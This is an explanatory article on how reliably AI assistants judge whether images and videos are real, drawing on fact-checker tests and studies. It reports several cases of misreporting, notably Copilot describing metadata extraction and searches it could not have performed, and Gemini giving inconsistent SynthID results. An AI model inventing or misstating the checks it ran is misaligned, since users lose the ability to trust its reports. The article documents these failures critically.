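# Should AI assistants say whether a photo, video or recording is authentic?

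## What is a person asking when they ask whether a picture is real?

AI assistants are chat programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. They accept text and pictures, and some also accept video and sound. People use them to check what they see online by uploading a photo, or tagging the assistant under a post, and asking "is this real?" A reply that the item is real, fake, altered or AI-generated is an authenticity verdict. The verdict is worded just as fluently when the assistant is guessing from a visual detail, such as how smoke looks, as when it is relying on a signed record inside the file.

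On Sunday 8 March 2026, a huge fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. The United States and Israel had begun striking Iran eight days earlier, and X, the social network where Grok answers users in public, was full of war footage, much of it false. A verified Turkish-language account posted a video of the Glasgow fire and described it as "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, an article by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, reports that when users asked Grok about the video, it said firefighters were tackling "a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building" and that the scene was consistent with reports of falling missile debris. In a later reply, Grok said the fire was from 2024, but still placed it in Tel Aviv. When another user asked whether a photo from the scene in Glasgow was real, Grok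 repeatedly answered that it was AI-generated.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), settled both cases by checking the clip and the photo against other sources, without relying on whether either looked generated. Its staff matched the clip to a video that Vyro Media had posted and the BBC had used. They traced the photo to a street near the station and compared its details with other images and reports from the scene.

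Other assistants also misidentified the clip. When Full Fact asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT matched it to footage of a residential fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv, which the Israeli outlet N12 had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024. A Gemini model also dated the clip to October 2024. ChatGPT's answer looked researched because it gave an outlet, a date and a street name, but it placed the clip in the wrong country.

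### Four questions in one

"Is this real?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Did a generative model, meaning a program that produces images, video or sound on request, make it?
2. Did someone alter a genuine recording?
3. Does it show what the caption says it shows?
4. Where did it first appear?

The Glasgow clip was filmed in Scotland, but its caption falsely placed it in Tel Aviv. No AI model made the clip, and Full Fact reported no alteration. A one-word answer would be misleading, because "real" would endorse the caption and "fake" would suggest that the fire never happened. The clip is an example of miscaptioned media, a genuine recording presented as showing another place, time or event. Sometimes only the date is wrong, as when three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a video of a September 2025 "Unite the Kingdom" march for one of the May 2026 march.

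An AI-generated picture can depict a real event. In March 2026, arsonists set fire to a Jewish charity's ambulances in Golders Green, London. Grok described an image of the burning ambulances as a real scene from the attack, but the image was AI-generated. Any assistant that searches the news could make the same mistake, because reports that confirm the event don't show where the picture came from.

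Even a perfect AI detector would miss some items. ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier knocked down by a blast, and a video game clip for Israeli missile defences at work. Simple editing is a separate problem, and Grok accepted as genuine an edited picture of the politician Andy Burnham running. An image can also be both AI-generated and edited. *Countering Misinformation* (2026), by the digital-rights group ASL19, describes a picture of a missile bearing a dedication to "Epstein Island victims" that began as an AI image and was then edited.

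An assistant can be right to warn about a post but wrong about what is false in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real but miscaptioned footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. A user who believed the label would have good reason to distrust the post, but would also conclude, wrongly, that there had been no fire. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Other kinds of falsehood are more common, though many of those will be claims in words.

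Finding a picture's first appearance often answers the remaining questions. A copy that predates the supposed event disproves the caption. But asking where a picture was taken assumes that somebody took it. The German broadcaster DW, in a *Fact check* (2025), asked Grok for the date, location and origin of an AI-generated image of a burning aircraft hangar. Grok named an airfield in Salisbury in England, Denver International Airport, and Tan Son Nhat airport in Ho Chi Minh City. It also treated a partly visible TikTok logo as evidence that the image was authentic, although a platform's logo shows only where a copy has circulated.

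### What an assistant has to go on

There are three kinds of evidence. The first is the content itself, such as shadows, hands, lettering, flags, street signs or the sound of an impact. The second is signals attached to the file or embedded in it. These include ordinary metadata, such as the camera model and date; Content Credentials, which are signed records of origin and editing under an open standard called C2PA; and watermarks such as Google's SynthID, which are often invisible and need a matching detector. The third is the outside record, such as earlier copies, news reports, maps and other people's pictures of the same street. Provenance, the record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since, can come from the file's signals or the outside record.

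Each kind of evidence bears on some of the four questions and is nearly useless for others.

| Evidence | Made by a model? | Altered? | Caption true? | First appearance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content itself | Sometimes, from visible flaws | Sometimes, from visible flaws | Partly, from signs, language and landmarks | Rarely |
| Signals in the file | Yes, if a supported tool left a mark that survives | Partly, if an edit history survives | Seldom | Partly, from the signer and date |
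| The outside record | Indirectly | Yes, if the original turns up | Often | Often |

An assistant that only looks at an image has just the content to go on, and may not have all of it. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude receives no metadata from the images people send it. It also works on reduced copies of large images. On the newer models, a 4K image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels shrinks to 2,576 by 1,449, which discards more than half the pixels. Anthropic says Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated and tells users not to rely on it for that. OpenAI says ChatGPT's model also works on resized images and does not process file names or metadata. So even if a photo carries an intact record of its origin, the model answering the question won't receive it unless a separate tool reads the file first.

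Search lets an assistant consult outside records, which is where Full Fact found its answers on Glasgow. It helps only if the assistant finds something about the particular item, not just about similar events. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, a genuine video showed fire running along drainage canals beside a boulevard. Grok attributed it to a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users supplied footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer. Grok replied that it had checked the sources again, naming the BBC, Al Jazeera and AP, and repeated the error. An assistant's statements about whether it has checked and what methods it uses are weak evidence, although the description of its methods that Grok gave RTÉ is plausible enough: "pattern recognition from training data, cross-references, and artifact spotting, not forensic lab tools".

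The outside record also takes time to form. Full Fact asked the assistants its questions just before publishing each article and again afterwards. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself once the article was out. But two Gemini models still accepted an AI image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, after a fact check had been published.

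An assistant's verdict can also depend on whether the user gives it the file or only a link. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface and had sent links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. OpenAI's objection about links is fair, because an assistant with only a link may be judging the caption and replies without having seen the picture.

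Checking a file for a watermark or credentials is different from looking at the picture. When users of the Gemini app upload a file and ask whether it is AI-generated, the app tests for SynthID and reads any Content Credentials. As Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains, a detected watermark means that Google's AI made or edited all or part of the item, but if none is detected, another company's AI may still have been used. OpenAI runs a separate checker for its own products and warns that a positive result does not show that the content is accurate, unedited or in its right context. OpenAI's images carry SynthID too, but Gemini currently recognises only Google's, so a careful person with an unfamiliar image has at least two checkers to try. Gemini's check would probably find nothing in an ordinary phone video of the Glasgow fire, and OpenAI's checker takes only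 images, audio files and PDFs. Neither could have shown that the fire was in Glasgow rather than Tel Aviv.

### Who asks, and why they ask an assistant

The best counts come from X, because people there ask Grok questions in public. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

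*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covered all languages and found a higher share of attempts to verify something, 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. Most of the prompts were not in English. About 77% of users appeared only once, which suggests that people ask in response to a particular post rather than out of habit. However, the exchanges were a random sample, which will miss some of each person's other requests.

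In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) drew a 10% sample of such queries to Grok from January and February 2026. They collected 47,899, which implies nearly half a million in two months. Only 5% of the answered queries concerned the authenticity of an image or video. That is probably an undercount, since the search terms included "is this true" and "is this correct" but not "is this real" or "is this AI".

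Private chats leave no public record, but there are signs of heavy demand for media checks outside X. By May 2026 people had used Google's SynthID verification 50 million times, and Google was extending it to Search and Chrome, 9to5Google reported in *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*. The share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people, according to the University of Oxford. A third of people who use chatbots for news use them to check whether a source is reliable, The Decoder reports from the same survey.

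Mentions of Grok surge during wars. They reached 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the first day of the strikes on Iran, against a daily average of 1.27 million. On 5 March, Elon Musk, who owns X, urged users to "fact check" any post with Grok. A single video can draw hundreds of requests. During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, a man posted an AI-generated clip of a wrecked airport, said it was real, and dared people to ask Grok. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that people tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 answers.

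People on X cannot ask a fact-checker through the platform, because X has no third-party fact-checking programme. It relies on Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate corrections to posts (Euronews, 2025). In the sample that Wack and Warren studied, Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median note that X displayed appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. About 84% of the questioned posts never got a note.

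Someone who doubts a genuine photograph has few places other than an AI assistant to confirm it. Fact-checkers mostly publish debunkings, and across 39 organisations only 8% of verdicts were "true". X's rules bar the display of any note confirming that a post is accurate. Yet when Grok gave a true or false answer, it judged 51.4% of the questioned posts to be true. Those are Grok's own judgments, though a second AI model agreed with roughly four in five of those it could resolve. If they are even roughly right, people often doubt accurate material.

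Some people ask strangers on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum for judging whether media is real or AI-generated. Users had submitted 7,945 items by April 2026, nearly all of them since May 2025. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, classified the reasons that commenters gave for their judgments. About 70% of the reasons concerned how the item looked or sounded, and 4% involved tracing it to a source.

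### Naming the errors

A false alarm is calling genuine media fake, and a miss is calling fake media genuine. Grok's answer on the Glasgow photo was a false alarm, and its answer on the Golders Green ambulances was a miss. Grok correctly treated the Glasgow clip as genuine but put it in the wrong country. That error is neither a false alarm nor a miss, so a test that scored only "real" against "fake" would mark the answer correct.

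Calibration is the match between how confident an assistant sounds and how often it is right. If it says it is "90% sure" of a hundred answers, about ninety of them should be correct. Grok gave no percentage for the Glasgow clip, but it stated what the video showed without qualification, which made it sound close to certain.

Abstention means declining to give a verdict because the evidence does not support one. It was rare in the 2026 sample, where Grok declined to give a verdict on 2.1% of the posts it replied to and gave a mixed answer on another 20%. An assistant can abstain on one of the four questions and still answer the others. If it had found the Vyro Media video, it could have confidently rejected the Tel Aviv caption without giving an opinion on whether anyone had retouched the clip.

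## How often have assistants' verdicts been right?

No single figure describes how accurate assistants are, because testers used different material and counted different mistakes. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed chatbots only genuine news photographs, so the results it published in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* can include false alarms but not misses. The media-analysis company NewsGuard used only AI-generated media in the test reported in *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), and could therefore record misses but not false alarms. Full Fact asked about claims its staff were about to debunk, a mix of fakes, miscaptioned footage and some claims with no picture.

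| Test | Date | Assistants | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | August 2025 | ChatGPT (o4-mini-high, then GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok (before Grok 4), Gemini, Claude, Copilot | Ten genuine news photos |
| Chomnalez and Marchl | January 2026 | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini | 20 AI-generated videos, with and without a visible watermark |
| Full Fact | From February 2026, published in August | Grok 4, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Claims the charity was checking |

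NewsGuard did not name the versions it tested. The Decoder presumes they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### Real photographs that assistants called fake

The Tow Center chose ten pictures of the kind of news event that attracts misinformation, all taken by photojournalists at prominent agencies. It asked each AI model it tested whether the picture was real and where it came from. A fact-checker could find out fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search. An answer counted as a success only if it gave the right location, date and photographer, and 14 of the 280 answers (5%) did. GPT-5, which came out during the study, did best but succeeded only a little more than a quarter of the time.

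That standard was strict. The models were best at identifying places, then dates, then photographers, so some of the 266 failures probably named the right city but the wrong photographer. That mistake doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a flood happened in Valencia. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant can check a caption.

The false alarms are harder to excuse, because the ten photographs were widely published pictures by professionals, about the easiest genuine images that an assistant with web access could be given. Every model labelled at least one of them AI-generated, and o4-mini-high, which OpenAI marketed as "great at visual reasoning", mislabelled six. Sometimes a model gave different verdicts on a downloaded copy and a screenshot of the same picture, calling one real and the other AI-generated.

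When the models wrongly called a real picture fake, their stated reason was often that no news outlet had published it. GPT-5 gave this reason for a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, adding that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press if it were real. That argument is reasonable when the search works, but GPT-5's search had missed the published photograph, and it treated the missing result as evidence of fabrication.

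### Why searching by description fails

Reverse image search engines such as TinEye turn a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns into a compact digital fingerprint, then search a database for matching fingerprints. A match is usually a copy of the same picture, and the page it appears on often has a caption and a credit.

Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test instead described the picture in words, searched the web for those words, and refined the search as they went. The description leaves out most of what makes the picture unique. One of the ten photographs showed a house in Azgour, Morocco, after the earthquake of September 2023. The o4-mini-high model placed it in the early weeks of the war in Ukraine, because a photo of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv also fitted the words "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen". A fingerprint search would have been unlikely to confuse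 the two pictures, because their pixels are different.

Searching by description can also go wrong from the start if a model misinterprets a clue. Perplexity correctly placed an Associated Press photo of the 2024 Valencia floods from a Spanish-style licence plate, southern European stonework and muddy brown water. It was the only one of the ten photographs that Perplexity's Pro Search got right. Grok picked out many of the same details but placed the flood in Venice, Italy, because somebody's shirt said "Venice Beach". Models that got the place wrong usually went on to search for the wrong date and photographer as well.

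Reasoning from visual clues is still useful for a picture with no earlier copy online, such as one that a bystander has just posted, because a fingerprint search will find nothing. The investigative group Bellingcat found that several of OpenAI's 2025 models beat Google Lens at working out where a photo was taken, and most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test could read out-of-focus signs at a Los Angeles protest. But the precision varies. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), most of the older models in a Bellingcat trial recognised a beach photo as Dutch but could not find the town. That result is enough to reject a caption that says Florida, but not to confirm one that names a specific Dutch town such as Noordwijk.

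GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a true reverse image search and returned links to pages containing the exact photograph. This partly explains its better score. The longer "Deep Research" and "Extended Thinking" modes made models more likely to answer, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Fakes without a logo

OpenAI's video generator, Sora, watermarks its videos with a small logo that moves around the frame. NewsGuard's analysts made 20 Sora videos, each based on a false claim from NewsGuard's database, and removed the logo with a free online tool. They uploaded both versions to each chatbot and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". That gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version.

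| Assistant | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0 of 40 |

The columns differ largely because the chatbots read the logo. In most tests where it was present, they cited it as evidence, and it also seemed to prompt them to search more thoroughly for fact checks. Even with the logo, Grok described one clip, about Chinese-made fighter jets supposedly going from Pakistan to Iran, as a segment from "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist.

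When the logo was absent, the chatbots sometimes claimed there was evidence for events that never happened. ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed, or were consistent with, a fabricated video of a US immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. All three chatbots vouched for a clip of an airline employee kicking a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat.

The sample is small and comes from one generator, and NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure. A chatbot that called every video fake would have scored perfectly. We can therefore learn little from the results about how often these products are right about an ordinary mix of real and fake clips. The results are still good evidence that, in January 2026, users could put very little trust in a chatbot's assurance that an unlabelled Sora video was real.

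Gemini did much better with images from Google's own generator, Nano Banana Pro. NewsGuard gave it five with the visible marks removed, and it identified all five. Google told NewsGuard that it had so far announced verification only for content made with its own AI.

Chatbots have sometimes failed to recognise images they generated themselves. For The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), reporters had ChatGPT create a photo of two people laughing, and moments later it failed to identify the picture as AI-generated. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported a similar case in the Philippines for the news agency AFP. When people asked a chatbot about a viral photo of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal, it did not recognise the photo as a fabrication, although it had generated it.

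The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans and found that the tools did better on real images than on fakes. Most of those tools were dedicated detectors, not assistants, so that result doesn't outweigh the false alarms the Tow Center found.

### Checks that never happened

Microsoft's Copilot gave the strangest answer the Tow Center recorded. Asked about a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot said it had extracted the camera metadata, run reverse image searches on three engines, used a Bellingcat tool that works out locations from shadows, and searched the records of the US Copyright Office. It concluded that someone named "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The uploaded file was a screenshot with no camera metadata, so Copilot could not have extracted any.

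A person who cannot tell whether a picture is authentic may reasonably judge how the assistant reached its verdict instead, but this does not protect them if the assistant invented its method. Most answers give little method to judge. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers in early 2026 named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. These figures cover all kinds of claims, not only images and video.

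Assistants also seldom say that they cannot detect AI-generated content. OpenAI told NewsGuard in an email that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of NewsGuard's tests. Gemini acknowledged the same limitation in 10% of tests and Grok in 13%. More typically, ChatGPT said that a Sora video about digital identity cards did "not appear to be AI-generated".

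An assistant with access to a real checking tool can still misreport the result. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the arrested activist Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to make her appear to be crying. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes three attempts to check the picture with Gemini. The first time, Gemini said that SynthID, Google's watermarking tool, had found signs of Google's AI, and The Intercept published a story on that basis. The second time, Gemini called the picture an authentic photograph and did not mention SynthID. The third time, it said SynthID showed that the image was not made with Google AI. Google could not reproduce the first result and did not explain the discrepancy. Outsiders had no easy way to test for the watermark, so The Intercept could not determine whether the first or third answer was wrong.

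Six months later, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reported a more consistent fault. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded one real and one AI-generated item to Gemini, varying the order. Each time, Gemini repeated the first file's SynthID watermark result for the second. It therefore reported a watermark in a real video if the user had asked about an AI-generated one first. Google said on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the problem, and Lead Stories' own tests appeared to confirm this.

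### Errors on claims in the news

Full Fact's test came closest to the moment when people need an answer. Reporters asked the assistants a neutrally worded question about each claim before an article appeared and again afterwards. The charity identified 39 major errors in the first five months.

The published list has 33 entries from before the articles appeared and six from afterwards. Six of the first 33 have nothing to do with judging media, such as Grok's false statement that the political party Reform UK had not said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. The other 27 fall into these groups:

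| Kind of error before publication | Entries |
|---|---|
| Accepting an AI-generated, edited or otherwise fake item | 14 |
| Giving the wrong place, date or event for a genuine recording | 10 |
| Taking a television scene or video game for real footage | 2 |
| Calling genuine footage AI-generated | 1 |

More than a third of the media errors therefore did not involve a fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton, while Gemini 2.5 Pro described it as a protest by Polish farmers. Grok described a traffic jam in Armenia as people leaving Crimea, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

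The 39 entries can't be converted into an error rate because Full Fact does not give the number of questions it asked. One entry can also cover as many as four models, and five of the six later entries are earlier errors that persisted. The questions were probably harder than average, because fact-checkers choose claims that have misled people. Grok appears in 23 of the first 33 entries and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven, but these counts don't support a ranking because Full Fact does not say whether every model answered every question.

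The second round of questions is more informative than the total because it shows which errors the assistants corrected. Every model that had misidentified a Green Party campaign video as an election celebration corrected itself after Full Fact's article came out. The same happened with the fake Ryanair photo. Grok and a Gemini model also cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected other answers. But Grok still accepted an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called real footage of a market fire AI-generated. Grok also dropped an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said that he was not the mayor.

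The corrections probably came from better evidence rather than a closer look at the picture. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a similar pattern in fact-checking, where leading models did poorly even with web search and advanced reasoning but improved when researchers gave them high-quality, curated evidence. An assistant that repeats a good fact check is useful, since many people would never find the article, but it can only do this after someone has written one.

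### How much the companies' objections matter

Full Fact tested the models through the developer interface, which bypasses the consumer app. This is a real limit on its results, as OpenAI and Google both pointed out. Consumer products add their own instructions and tools to a model, such as the SynthID check in Gemini's app. Full Fact says it cannot tell which versions people get in the apps. However, the models it tested evidently had some access to the web, because they cited Full Fact's articles.

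OpenAI's other objection, about the use of links instead of files, probably matters more, but uploading the file doesn't make the verdicts reliable. NewsGuard uploaded its videos, and ChatGPT still failed on 37 of 40 once the logo was removed. Those videos were newly made, so ChatGPT had no earlier copies or fact checks to find, which made the task harder than judging a viral post.

Google's complaint about out-of-date models applies to the two 2.5 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept calling the market fire AI-generated, was part of what Full Fact described as Google's most recent generation. Google ran its own retest on its website after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the charity's fact checks were already online. The retest therefore shows how Gemini handles a question fact checkers had already answered, whereas most of the listed errors came before the fact checks were published.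 X, whose Grok appears most often on the list, did not respond.

The objections are good reasons not to treat Full Fact's results as a measurement of today's apps. But they do not show that the apps don't make the same mistakes, and ordinary users saw Grok's false answers about the Glasgow fire on X itself.

### One clip, many answers: Grok in two wars

Reports from the wars with Iran show how one assistant answered many questions about the same item, which the three tests mostly do not. In June 2025, DFRLab examined Grok's 312 replies about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. Before volunteers attached a correction to the post, 31% of the replies said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The share was 34% including replies that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes switched between confirming and denying the destruction within the same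 minute. It claimed to read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

About a third of Grok's early answers wrongly confirmed that the video was real. After the correction appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, but some later replies still called the footage real.

Accurate news reports could also mislead Grok. It accepted another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, and based its answer on real coverage of the strikes by CBS News, CNN and Newsweek. It was steadier when users asked about a written rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In the more than 170 replies that DFRLab looked at, Grok consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

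Assistants have also been wrong about genuine footage, as in the war that began in February 2026. After a missile hit a girls' school in Minab in southern Iran, people asked Grok about a real video of the aftermath. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, collected three incompatible answers that Grok gave over about a day. Grok told some users that the video showed the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and others that it showed a 2021 attack in Kabul. It later told some that the video did come from Minab. When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar claim, Grok linked to an NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video, then said that the details "all match exactly". The journalist Nilo Tabrizy matched the building to a location in Minab.

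ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* adds that Grok said pictures of graves dug for the Minab victims were taken in Jakarta, Indonesia. It also reports that Grok gave two wrong answers about an AI-generated video of missiles raining down, which was silent even at the moment of impact. When someone asked in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza.

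Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media-literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question, so changing the language can change the answer. That is plausible, but one pair of answers isn't enough to show it. Grok had already given contradictory replies to similar questions about the 2025 airport video, so the English and Arabic answers might have differed by chance. Asking the same question repeatedly in each language would show whether the language makes a difference.

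Journalists were looking for errors, so their examples overrepresent Grok's wrong answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a sample with the opposite bias, because it included only replies that drew on a professional fact-checker. These were replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok posted 560 of them in 17 languages during the first 40 days of the war, including 147 on the first day and 214 on the second. Some correctly traced footage to the Minab school or identified AI-generated images. The two collections show that Grok gave both good and bad answers about the same war, but neither can be used to calculate how often it was right.

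### Newer models and claims in words

Chatbots have done better with written claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. In an earlier comparison by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, Grok-3's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, which Wack and Warren note was 59.3%. The posts were not chosen to test whether Grok could authenticate pictures, and good results on written claims are not a reason to trust a chatbot's verdict on a video.

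*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used images to test models newer than any in the NewsGuard or Full Fact trials, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, in a research set-up rather than in consumer apps. The task was to judge whether the situation in an image was factual, however the image was made, so an AI-generated picture of a real event could count as true. The test had 377 images of supported situations and 1,150 of false ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates on the two groups, so guessing would score about 50%.

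With no tools, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 75.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 72.2% and the older GPT-5.2 65.8%. The researchers then gave some of the models web search, reverse image search and tools for comparing pictures, and also graded whether each explanation included enough evidence.

| Model | Balanced accuracy without tools | With tools | Sufficient evidence without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
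| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |

The tools improved the evidence far more than they improved the verdicts. This still helps users, who can check an answer that comes with a relevant source. But even with the tools, GPT-5.5 did not give enough evidence about half the time.

Two models with similar overall scores made nearly opposite mistakes. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 97% of the false images but accepted only 29% of the true ones. GPT-5.2 accepted 86% of the true images but rejected only 46% of the false ones. On this evidence, a test that used only fakes, as NewsGuard's did, would probably overstate Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy, and a test using the Tow Center's ten genuine photographs would probably overstate GPT-5.2's.

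## Can a model tell a generated image by looking at it?

The EviScene results suggest that accuracy depends both on how well a judge can tell real from fake and on how readily the judge says "fake". In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 AI models and 1,667 adults the same test and measured the two separately.

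The researchers took 70 real face photographs from a public collection and, in July 2025, had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each recreate every face. People and models first saw four labelled examples. Each person then judged 20 portraits, 10 of them real, while each model judged 198, one at a time, without file names or metadata. For each portrait, the models answered "REAL" or "AI", rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and gave a one-sentence reason.

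### Seeing a difference and choosing an answer

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara each judge 100 AI images and 100 real photographs.

| Judge | AI images caught | Real photos called AI | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2 | −1 |
| Cara | 50 | 2 | 74% | 2 | +1 |

Ana has the best score, but all three are equally good at telling the two kinds of image apart. Imagine that every image gives a judge some impression of fakeness. The impressions from real photographs form one bell curve, and those from AI images form another, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. A judge says "AI" when the impression passes a cut-off, and the criterion, c, is the distance of that cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. Both come from the error rates:

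d′ = z(share of AI images caught) − z(share of real photos called AI)

c = −½ × [z(share of AI images caught) + z(share of real photos called AI)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. Ben's d′ is therefore 2 − 0 = 2, and his c is −½ × (2 + 0) = −1. A negative c means a judge leans towards "AI", and a positive c means the judge leans towards "real". Ben could match Ana's accuracy just by becoming less suspicious. A judge with a d′ of 0 would gain nothing from moving the cut-off, because the two curves would lie on top of each other.

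### Sharper than people, but less even-handed

In June 2026, Kim and colleagues tested 14 models, and the best did about as well as people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later, they tested five new releases. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol reached 92.8% balanced accuracy, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 correctly identified every AI image but mislabeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI.

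| Judge | AI images caught | Real photos called AI | Balanced accuracy | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 92.8% | +0.44 |
| claude-fable-5 | 100% | 22.7% | 88.6% | −0.97 |
| claude-opus-4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 64.0% | −1.10 |
| llama-4-maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 58.3% | +1.45 |
| All adults | 84.7% | 14.3% | 85.2% | about 0 |

Claude-fable-5 came second, although it was better at distinguishing generated images from real photographs. Its d′ was 3.41, compared with 3.13 for gpt-5.6-sol and 2.33 for people in their twenties. If it had kept that sensitivity and moved its cut-off to the midpoint, its calculated balanced accuracy would have been about 96%. The 22.7% of real photographs it called AI also comes from its worst run. With five other sets of labelled examples, its balanced accuracy averaged 91.9%, so it can't have called more than about 16% of real photographs AI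 on average.

The 19 models' decision criteria, which measure bias toward answering "AI" or "real", ranged from −1.10 to +1.45. Claude-opus-4.8 answered "AI" for 87% of the images, while llama-4-maverick accepted nearly all of them as real. Only a few models came close to treating real and generated images evenly. Price did not predict performance, and claude-opus-4.8 scored 22.7 points below the cheaper claude-sonnet-4.6.

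People's average criterion stayed near zero at every age, even though their sensitivity fell from 2.33 in their twenties to 0.87 in their sixties. Older participants were worse at telling real images from generated ones, but as a group they were no more gullible or suspicious. An average near zero does not show that a typical person is neutral, because people who lean in opposite directions could cancel each other out, whereas each model's figure describes a single judge. The volunteers also recruited one another online, and only 79 were in their sixties.

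### The same picture, a different answer

Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with each model, changing the four labelled examples each time. On average, a model changed its answer at least once for 25.7% of the images. Claude-fable-5 did so least often, for 11.4% of the images, while gpt-5.6-terra did so for 36.7%. Even gpt-5.6-sol dropped to 84.5% balanced accuracy with one set of examples.

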